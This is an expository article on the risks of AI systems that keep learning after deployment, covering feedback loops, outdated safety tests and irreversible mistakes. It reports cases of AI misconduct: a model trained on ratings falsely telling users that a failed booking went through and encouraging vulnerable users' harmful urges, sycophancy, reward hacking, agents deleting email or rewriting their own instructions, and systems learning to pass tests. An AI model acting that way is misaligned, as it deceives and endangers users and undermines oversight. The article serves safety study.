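# Deploying adaptive AI systems in environments that operators cannot control

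## What an adaptive system is, and what its operators cannot control

Most AI systems are fixed. Engineers train a model on a large body of data, test it and release it, and its weights, memory and instructions then stay the same until the next approved release. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and that determine its response to any input. An adaptive system keeps changing after release in response to the people it serves, the web pages it reads, the results of its own actions and whatever else it encounters in use. A system's operator is whoever deploys it and is responsible for what it does, which may be the company that trained the model or a business that built a product on top of it.

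The fixed design has a long record of success. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call it "train-then-fix" and give as examples the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and experimental fusion reactors. Each of these systems finished learning before it was put to use. They point out that this worked because the setting stayed much the same, or engineers could simulate it accurately, or the job was short.

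Testing before release covers a system as it was when tested. If its later behaviour depends on its surroundings, so does its later safety. An operator then needs to know how the system can change, who approves the changes, and how much of the surroundings anyone controls.

### Four ways a deployed system changes

Researchers usually sort self-changing systems by the part that changes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides an agent (a model that acts through tools as well as answering questions) into model, context, tools and architecture. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses a similar division into model, memory, tools and workflow. For an operator, it is more useful to sort systems by who can approve a change before it takes effect.

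Retraining the weights on usage data is the most thorough kind of change. The software company Cursor does this with Composer, its model for writing and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records how people respond to the model's work, and the training system condenses billions of tokens (fragments of words) from those interactions into scores. It then adjusts all the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common, which produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model. The company runs automated tests on the checkpoint and, if they show no significant regression, releases it to users, as often as every five hours. Nobody could study each version by hand at that pace, so approval depends almost entirely on the tests. In most other companies, people still decide when to retrain. Behdin and colleagues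 would like the system to trigger its own updates, because they argue that human timing limits it to what humans already know.

A system can also adapt without changing its weights, by rewriting the text and code it works from. It saves notes about a user, instructions to itself or small programs, then reads them at the start of the next task and acts differently as a result. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives research examples: ExpeL extracts reusable lessons from experience, Voyager accumulates skills as runnable programs, and Gödel Agent modifies its own implementation. Keeping a log counts as adaptation only when the log affects the system's later behaviour.

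Who approves such a change varies by product. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process, called dreaming, that searches an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then reorganises the agent's memory accordingly. The customer can have the changes applied automatically or review them first. ChatGPT's memory gives the user less control. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the software now selects what to keep in the background, including things it has inferred, and revises entries over time. OpenAI acknowledges that the page summarising these memories may not show all of them, so users may be unable to review every entry.

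A language model can learn within one long conversation or task without saving anything to files or changing its weights. It bases each step on its context, the text so far, so an error message, a correction or a line on a stranger's web page changes what it does next. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a finite context can support enough of it over a long deployment. Models have become better at learning from practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Nobody approves what a model learns during a task. Fixed systems also learn this way, so freezing a model does not make its behaviour constant. The main safeguard is that the effect disappears when the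 conversation ends, which gives less protection when one task runs for weeks.

Selection among versions or copies can change a service even if no single version learns anything. In an A/B test, which Cursor used on Composer, an operator gives two checkpoints to different groups of users, compares them on a metric and keeps the better one. Whoever chose the metric in effect approves the change. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports a minor form of selection in OpenAI's personal agents, known as dots, which automatically choose among several models for each task. Selection can also happen without any operator intending it, if customers keep and copy whichever agents bring in the most business, and then there is no approval step.

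### Policy, feedback signal, exploration and regret

Another Cursor model, Tab, proposes the next edit while a programmer types. It illustrates, on a small scale, the terms that arguments about adaptive systems depend on. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its scoring: 0.75 points if the programmer accepts a suggestion, minus 0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing.

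A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it has observed. Here it takes in the code on the screen and either shows a suggestion or stays silent. The feedback signal is the measured result that learning pushes up, in this case the score. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

points, so a policy that maximises the score shows a suggestion whenever *p* is above 25%.

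At the start, *p* is unknown. If the system never shows a certain kind of suggestion, it scores 0 every time and gets no evidence of whether programmers would have liked it. It has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are unknown to learn from them. Cursor's method makes the policy partly random, then makes actions that scored well more likely and those that scored badly less likely.

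Regret is the gap between how well a learner does and how well some chosen standard of comparison would have done. If programmers would accept one kind of suggestion 10% of the time, and each showing loses 0.15 points on average while staying silent loses nothing, then a learner that shows it twenty times before giving up has a regret of 3 points against a policy that never showed it. A learner can also build up regret by staying silent. If programmers would accept another kind 40% of the time, each showing earns 0.15 points on average, so a learner that stays silent through a hundred opportunities has a regret of 15 points against a policy that showed it every time.

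The arithmetic leaves out code quality and the possibility of a ruinous loss, and such omissions matter a good deal elsewhere. The score measures a keystroke, so a suggestion with a subtle bug still gets 0.75 if a hurried programmer accepts it. Adding up gains and losses also makes sense only while no single loss is ruinous. That holds for unwanted suggestions, which are a nuisance, but a system that explored by making twenty bank transfers could empty an account.

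### Four powers an operator may lack

In an uncontrolled environment the operator cannot choose the inputs, vouch for the feedback, reset the situation, or stop others from reacting.

People are the main reason inputs are hard to choose. Cursor can accurately simulate the computer on which Composer runs commands, but Jackson and colleagues found it much harder to simulate the person directing the work. That is a large part of why they train on real users.

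Behdin and colleagues compare the feedback a robot vacuum cleaner gets in the factory with the feedback it gets in a home. In the factory, instruments can score every run. In a home, feedback is sporadic at best, and a worn sensor may send misleading readings that corrupt what the machine learns.

The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of learning from reward, assumes that resetting is possible. It treats the world as a set of states to which the learner can return, governed by fixed rules. The same authors note that these assumptions rarely hold in deployment, and they prefer a formalism called the history process. In it, the environment is a function that takes the entire sequence of past actions and observations, plus the next action, and gives the probabilities of what the system will observe next. Every step lengthens the history, so the system never faces exactly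 the same situation twice. An operator can restore an old checkpoint of the model, but doing so does not undo the system's effects on customers, prices and inboxes.

Prediction is even harder because others react to what the system does. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one type of content changes what its users like, and markets respond to automated trading. The system then learns from an environment that its earlier behaviour helped to produce.

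Three examples show how far these powers can vary. The ratings are rough judgements.

| How far can the operator... | Draughts program | Ride-matching service | Personal agent with email and web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose the inputs? | Largely | Partly | Hardly |
| vouch for the feedback? | Fully | Mostly | Partly |
| reset the situation? | Fully | Hardly | Hardly |
| keep others from reacting? | Largely | Hardly | Hardly |

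Even in draughts, a program's operator does not choose the opponent's moves. But the rules define every legal move, the result of a game is clear, each new game starts from the same position, and the opponent can respond only by moving a piece. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved the game in 2007, and Behdin and colleagues cite their program as a case where a fixed policy is enough, because further learning could not improve its results.

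A ride-matching service, such as Lyft's, decides which driver to send to which passenger. The operator cannot control who wants a ride or when a concert ends, though every request arrives in a narrow, predictable form. It can trust much of the feedback because its own platform records which rides took place. It cannot undo the effects of a match, because each one moves a car and changes which matches are possible next, and drivers and passengers adjust their habits to the service. These limits matter less because a bad match usually wastes only a few minutes.

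The personal agent is at the far end. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, describes a dot as working around the clock on its own cloud computer, learning continuously from feedback, and connecting to more than 4,000 apps. Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can supply part of its input, and Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that each dot will get its own email address. The user's approval is real feedback, but she often sees only the finished work. Nobody can unsend a message that its recipient has read. Shops, correspondents and other people's agents can respond to the agent, including by trying to exploit it.

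Permissions can change these ratings considerably. The dot that Voorhees set up in *OpenAI's Dots* (2026) could at first access only its own virtual computer, and it asked before using each further tool. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules set by the user and a separate check before the agent acts. The user must approve purchases, according to Ortiz, and can stop or redirect a task from an activity view. A dot with no outside connections is more like the draughts program than like the same dot with access to email and payments. Fewer connections mean fewer unchecked inputs, and the approval step lets the user prevent a purchase that could not be reversed. Neither measure makes a stranger's web page trustworthy. The remaining control is split between OpenAI, which controls the model, and the user, who decides what it may access.

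### What is in commercial use in late 2026

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik wrote that deployed AI models learn "essentially nothing" and that human experts have to rebuild them with new data. This is a fair description of common practice for model weights. Jackson and colleagues called Cursor's approach to retraining Tab, with a new version every two hours or less, unusual because most providers release a new model only every few months. Usage data also reaches other companies' models, but more slowly. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it may use their chats and saved memories to improve its models if they leave a setting switched on. A model updated this way is still a fixed system in the sense used here, as long as the company tests and approves each release.

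The description is now out of date on memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can use to personalise its answers. On 2 December OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots, advertised as assistants that "learn what matters to you", were available worldwide on the Plus subscription. For businesses, Anthropic launched dreaming in May as a research preview, with the underlying memory feature in public beta. One early customer, the legal software company Harvey, saw its agents complete about six times as many tasks in its own tests. That figure comes from a product announcement, but it does explain the commercial interest.

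Any large language model, fixed or adaptive, can learn within a task. Selection is also used commercially, in Cursor's live comparisons between versions of Composer.

People disagree about what operators should do about this. The most cautious view is that a system should not learn in open environments at all, because surroundings that nobody has checked would shape what it becomes. Behdin and colleagues take the opposite view, that the best systems never stop learning where a trustworthy feedback signal exists and the world is too complex to master in advance. Advocates of constrained learning would let a system adapt but rule out or limit certain actions and changes, whatever the feedback. Advocates of staged deployment would gradually give a system more users, more powers and more freedom to change, with each step depending on evidence from the last. Others would confine learning to a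 sandbox, a closed setting whose inputs and effects the operator controls, and release only a system that no longer learns.

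## The case for caution: the surroundings decide what the system learns

The cautious view does not depend on a careless operator or a badly built model. Its most basic argument would apply to a competent company with good intentions:

1. A learning system moves towards whatever raises its feedback signal.
2. In an uncontrolled environment, that signal depends on how users respond, what rivals and attackers do, and what the system's own earlier actions have changed.
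3. The operator can influence these things but does not choose them.
4. The operator therefore does not fully choose what the system learns.

A learner with little data may never find the behaviour that scores best, but learning from feedback means moving towards it. Operators keep real influence. Cursor's scoring rule for Tab, for example, sets how likely acceptance must be before a suggestion is worth showing. But programmers' choices determine which suggestions meet that threshold. If they became hurried and accepted more code without reading it, the system would learn a different policy from the same scoring rule. So the dispute is mostly about how far the surroundings can move a system from what its operator intended, and whether the operator would notice.

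### When a prediction changes what it predicts

A system creates some of its own surroundings. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome.

Standard training looks for the model with the lowest error on data from a fixed source. Here the source depends on the model in use. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on that model. An operator who keeps retraining on fresh data follows the rule

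θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ(current)).

A stable point is a model that this rule returns unchanged. It is the best fit to data that it helped to create.

The paper's example is a biased coin, and the same equations fit the bank. Suppose that 70% of high-risk applicants and 30% of low-risk applicants would default if everyone paid the same interest rate. The bank forecasts default rates of 50% + θ for the high-risk group and 50% − θ for the low-risk group, and sets interest rates to match. The true default rates then become 70% + 0.2θ for the high-risk group and 30% − 0.2θ for the low-risk group.

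| Model | Forecast for high-risk group | Share who then default |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 70% | 74% |
| Second version | 74% | 74.8% |
| Third version | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point, θ = 20% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 25% | 75% | 75% |

At the stable point, the forecast is exactly right and retraining changes nothing. Yet five in every hundred high-risk borrowers default only because of the forecast. In the other group, cheaper loans prevent five defaults per hundred borrowers. An operator who checked the model only against incoming data would find no fault with it.

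Once a model's own influence is counted, the model with the lowest error has θ = 20% ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 33%, which differs from the stable point. It forecasts that 83.3% of the high-risk group will default, and 76.7% do. The forecast is wrong by almost seven points, but average squared error is 0.1833, down from 0.1875 at the stable point, because a group in which more people default is easier to predict. A learner that could account for its own influence would therefore score better by exaggerating its forecasts, and more high-risk borrowers would default as a result.

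Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if the error measure is smooth and bowl-shaped and the data react weakly enough to changes in the model. In the bank example, each round of retraining closes four-fifths of the remaining gap. If the data react more strongly, retraining may never settle. A traffic app might report that a road is clear, which sends everyone down it, then report that it is jammed, which empties it, and keep alternating.

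Later work extends the theory but also makes it less reassuring. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining can reach stable points with neural networks too, and describes a variant that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst available model, the one with the highest error once its own effect on the data is included. The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption fails when competitors learn or users remember earlier deployments, so a real service may have no stable point.

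A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests how such a loop works in a commercial product. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group until each user had received one. Among 100,000 users from this group, late-night use was 14.75% higher than among 100,000 others during the campaign, and still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after it ended.

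Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been underestimating people's taste for celebrity videos. The reminders revealed that taste, and later updates filled feeds with related material. Random assignment makes the rise itself hard to doubt, but the researchers inferred the explanation from how the feeds changed. They argue that persuasion and novelty fit the data less well. By its own measure the recommender had improved, because it better predicted what people would watch, but the platform had wanted people to go to bed.

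### Learners that gain by changing their own inputs

In the bank example, a model could lower its error by making people more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when a learner will exploit such an opportunity. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. The change can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted, or bad, as when a news recommender becomes more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

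An incentive can exist without affecting a learner. A recommender trained only to predict the next click never connects today's choice of article with next month's audience, so it behaves as if it had nothing to gain from changing that audience. Researchers call such an incentive hidden, and they built very small tests to find out what reveals it. In one, a program guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, so a program can make its later task easier by scoring worse now.

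Ordinary training almost never produced learners that gave up present accuracy to make later tasks easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to make that trade, even though the scoring rule stayed the same. Cursor's A/B tests of Composer add a similar outer layer of selection, though with far fewer candidates.

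The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw gradually left. Population-based training improved predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. The researchers had built these changes into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method can amplify them. They tried to prevent this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

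Later researchers looked at systems that do plan ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They propose predicting these shifts before deployment and penalising any that go beyond a range judged safe, based, for example, on how preferences would change without the system. They tested the method on simulated users.

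The problem appeared in a cruder form in language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before this, the model's safety training had made it behave well in nearly all of the paper's scenarios. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

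In another scenario, people described harmful urges to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else proper advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the safety scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

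These users were language models, and the researchers had described the vulnerable ones as gullible, so the cues were probably clearer than they would be with real people. But the same result requires only a small minority of real people to reward bad advice. The result also makes an average rating poor evidence of safety, because 98% of conversations can be fine while the rest are harmful.

### Tay and the GPT-4o update

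Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. The company promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised, as Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

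Tay is good evidence that an operator cannot choose the inputs a system receives in public, but it is weaker evidence about learning. According to eWeek, some of Tay's posts parroted users, and a fixed program that repeats what people tell it would have produced those posts too.

The GPT-4o case is much better documented. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too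 much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and chose to launch because of the users' reaction. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

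The GPT-4o case supports the claim that users' feedback can pull a model away from what its maker wants, even when the maker has a written policy against sycophancy. It does not show what happens when a system learns by itself in use. OpenAI chose the new signal, decided when to train, reviewed the result and approved the release, so GPT-4o was a fixed system throughout. That is why the company had a known earlier version to restore. Cursor's Composer, with its five-hour training cycle, could have gone through nine more versions in the two days it took to recognise the fault in GPT-4o, each trained partly on reactions to the one before. Cursor has caught reward hacking in its live training.

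### Why test results go out of date

OpenAI had no test for the fault that mattered. The other main argument for caution is that the results of a sound test may stop applying once the system changes. A test of one version supports a claim about a later one only if the two behave alike in the respects that matter, and nobody knows whether they do without checking. Each unchecked change therefore weakens the evidence the operator relied on to approve the release.

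Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues formalize this in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. Let *z* be everything in the system that can change, including memory and weights, and let *x* be an input. The system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both, p(· | *z*, *x*). If *z* never changes, testers and users get outputs from the same distribution. If *z* changes, the tests covered only its starting value, and each copy that learns from a different user moves away from that value along its own path.

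The change can happen without an attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a scenario in which a coding assistant passes a test for refusing to write malware and then learns from its users. Some users object to refusals by saying they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that users are usually satisfied when it gives way after an objection. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less, until the test report no longer describes its behavior. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step is ordinary learning from feedback.

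Developers today apply safety training late, and little comes afterwards to disturb it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage. When a system keeps learning in use, that learning comes last instead. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, similarly predicts that the "factory settings" for good behaviour in future systems with general intelligence could wear away over a long life of learning. He reasons mainly from animals and people, and concludes that society should expect no more of such systems than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

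Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest a system after every change when it changes often and differently for each user, and a test must be large to catch rare failures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a system that learns from everything it encounters would also learn from the tests, and might get better at passing them without getting safer. Monitoring during use is only a partial substitute for retesting. Developers usually calibrate monitors on the released version, so a monitor may miss new kinds of failure that the system develops later.

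An operator also cannot take good performance as a sign that a system is still safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict the results of their own actions, distinguishes adapting to a change from showing that the adapted system still deserves its earlier safety approval. It finds little direct evidence that the approval can be rechecked automatically. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that to certify a model, inspectors would have to examine its weights, the rule that updates them, or its behaviour after an update, as well as its answers.

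The argument shows only that an operator cannot fully rely on out-of-date test results. The system may have become safer since it was tested. Test results also go out of date at very different rates. A malware test remains almost as informative after the system saves a note about someone's preferred date format, but may not after months of weight updates. Only experiments on systems that change themselves can establish how often they lose safe behaviour.

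Fixed systems have a similar problem. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 companies that develop or host models. None gave outsiders enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system customers were using. A company can close that gap for a fixed system by publishing version records. For an adaptive system, even a complete record would show that the versions differ but not whether the difference matters.

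### The argument about open-ended systems

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make the strongest version of this argument, about systems meant to keep producing new things indefinitely. They call a system open-ended if its outputs, such as programs or scientific ideas, are both novel and learnable to an observer. Outputs are novel if an observer who stops learning will always face later outputs that are harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who watches for longer predicts them better.

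Unpredictability is thus part of the definition. Whoever approves such a system will later face outputs that they could not have anticipated well. An ordinary learner at least pursues a fixed reward, which gives some idea of where it is heading, and the authors think that open-ended systems lack even that. They conclude that safety cannot be something an operator verifies once. They define the estimated risk of an output *A* at time *t* as

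R(*A*) = the expected harm from *A*, given what the observer knows at *t*,

and count *A* as acceptable if R(*A*) is at or below a threshold ε. Certification fails over time if one future output is below the threshold and a still later one is above it.

The formula captures less than intended. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so the observer could see the trouble coming. Harm that nobody could have estimated at *t* is more worrying. The definition also covers harmless novelty, such as a system that writes increasingly strange poems. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a related gap when they say that their claim about alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

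The paper's examples come from existing agents that are not fully open-ended. When its working memory filled up, one agent running on the popular OpenClaw software lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's email. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The paper places such agents on a continuum between static and open-ended systems, and predicts that the risks will appear in them in weaker form. That seems right for products like Composer, which has a fixed scoring rule.

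The authors say they do not want broad limits on development, although the paper's title sounds like a call for a halt. They want companies to test their oversight mechanisms rigorously and governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. They also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. In their view, a tool for making art or games can favour novelty, while one used in medicine or robotics should explore more slowly.

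### What real users reveal

The GPT-4o episode also supports critics of this caution. The model had passed its tests, the experts had voiced only a vague doubt, and wide use exposed the fault within two days. OpenAI concludes that its evaluations will not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. An operator who kept the system away from real users until it seemed safe might never have found this fault.

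This is a strong argument for releasing systems and watching them closely, but a weaker one for letting them learn from what happens, because an operator can watch a fixed system just as well, investigate a complaint and correct the next version. Operators can get some of the benefit even before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. This covers a realistic range of situations, but it cannot fully show how people would respond to the new model, since the people in those conversations were reacting to the old one.

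Users also expose only the faults they can see and dislike. The simulated travellers in the experiment by Williams and colleagues gave good ratings to a false booking confirmation, and a system that learned from those ratings would have become more dishonest with experience. OpenAI's users helped reveal the sycophancy, but staff recognised it by reading users' feedback alongside other signs. In the A/B test the week before, users' ratings had counted in the update's favour.

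## The case for caution: mistakes that cannot be undone

When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it repaired the model but could not undo anything users had done on the faulty version's advice. An error is irreversible if no later action can restore what was lost. Systems that do not adapt make such errors too, but adaptive systems have an extra difficulty. A system that learns by trial has to make some mistakes, and most of the mathematics of learning assumes that the system can recover from all of them.

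### Why most guarantees assume recoverable mistakes

Guarantees in learning theory usually limit regret. Typically, they ensure that average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the learner gains experience, even if total regret keeps growing. That is good enough for Cursor's Tab, where good suggestions can make up for unwanted ones.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a small problem with two actions, *a* and *b*, in which no learner can be guaranteed to do well. In one possible world, *a* earns a point every time, while taking *b* even once leads to a state that gives no points from then on, whatever the learner does. In another, the two actions swap roles. A learner that does not know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, so every rule for choosing does badly forever in at least one of them. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. An algorithm that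 keeps trying random actions eventually enters every trap it encounters.

Theorists usually set up their models so that irreversible mistakes either cannot happen or are not counted. Many require the environment to be ergodic, which means that from any state some course of action eventually leads to any other. Others return the learner to its starting point after each episode, as happens with each new game of draughts. A less obvious method compares the learner only with the best that anyone could do from the learner's current position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner stuck in a trap then counts as a success, because every action there is equally useless.

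These assumptions suit board games and simulators. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), they fail for most physical systems, which would break before exploring much. They also fail for an agent that can send email or spend money. But irreversibility is a property of the environment, separate from whether a system keeps learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) proves that continual learning is possible in both ergodic and non-ergodic environments.

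Average reward can hide the risk of an irreversible loss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on an average of one trip in a hundred. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, so a learner that maximises the average per trip chooses the direct route. But a robot that always takes that route makes an average of only 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

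A learner can also ruin itself without any single fatal step. In another of the paper's examples, a gambler bets everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the gambler's money and tails removes 40%. Averaged over all possible gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail turn 100 dollars into 90, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with 100 dollars, the average after 100 rounds is about 13,000 dollars because a few gamblers win enormous sums, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents. Baumann and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm, free to choose how much to bet, also ended up losing money.

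### How small risks multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the usual sum of rewards with a product. They write μ for the probability of avoiding disaster on a given step, provided that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding disaster over *T* steps is then

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Each factor is already conditional on surviving the earlier steps, so the formula holds even when the risks on different steps are related. If every factor is 0.999, the product is about 37% after 1,000 steps and under 0.01% after 10,000.

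| Risk of disaster per step | Chance of none in 1,000 steps | Chance of none in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Most of an assistant's actions carry no risk of an irreversible mistake, so the relevant count is the number of dangerous steps. That number can still be large for a system that drives, performs surgery or moves money.

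The product also shows why the usual guarantee about averages is too weak. If a learner's risk at step *t* is 1/*t*, starting from the second step, its average risk shrinks towards zero, but its chance of surviving *T* steps is exactly 1/*T*, or 0.1% after 1,000 steps. If the risk falls as 1/*t*² instead, the chance of survival never drops below 50%. A safe learner therefore has to keep its total risk over the whole run small.

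### Why a guarantee of optimality requires trying everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal than low regret. It requires that, wherever the agent ends up, its choices from then on become as good as any still open to it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an idealised agent, Inq, that achieves this in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Inq explores more when it expects exploration to reveal more about which world it is in.

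In a later paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that for any agent with such a guarantee, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability.

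The title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's own destruction. Either the agent destroys itself, or it permanently loses the ability to do so. Losing that ability would leave most capable agents with little they could do. For example, a robot that can drive across a bridge can also drive off it, so making the fall impossible would mean keeping the robot off the bridge.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever. The paper calls this assumption "No Heaven".

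1. Choose any behaviour, such as pulling a lever. Suppose that the agent has pulled it nine times and never does so again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly until the tenth pull and then gives maximal reward for ever. A program could compute this world, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
3. Without a tenth pull, the agent has the same experiences in both worlds. By the No Heaven assumption, its rewards stay below the maximum. In the second world it could have had the maximum at any time by pulling the lever, so it is not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
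4. The agent must therefore pull the lever a tenth time and, by the same reasoning, an eleventh, without end. The argument works for any computable sequence of actions, however long.
5. If some sequence has at least a probability ε of causing an event each time, the chance that *n* separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps in environments that contain them. This result is more troubling because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. The agent only has to do well eventually, from wherever it has landed, but even the exploration needed for that is fatal or crippling. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he could not settle the question without jumping.

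### Learning from a mentor

An agent that cannot safely find things out for itself needs another source of knowledge. One option is a mentor, a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask or hand control to. A human driver might mentor a driving system, and a surgeon might mentor a surgical robot.

Cohen and colleagues offer an agent of this kind, called Mentee, as an answer to the theorem. Mentee explores only by letting the mentor choose the action, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more by watching. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its chance of deferring falls to zero.

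They also tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever, and the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outscored both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own, including Inq, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration safe, so Mentee can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

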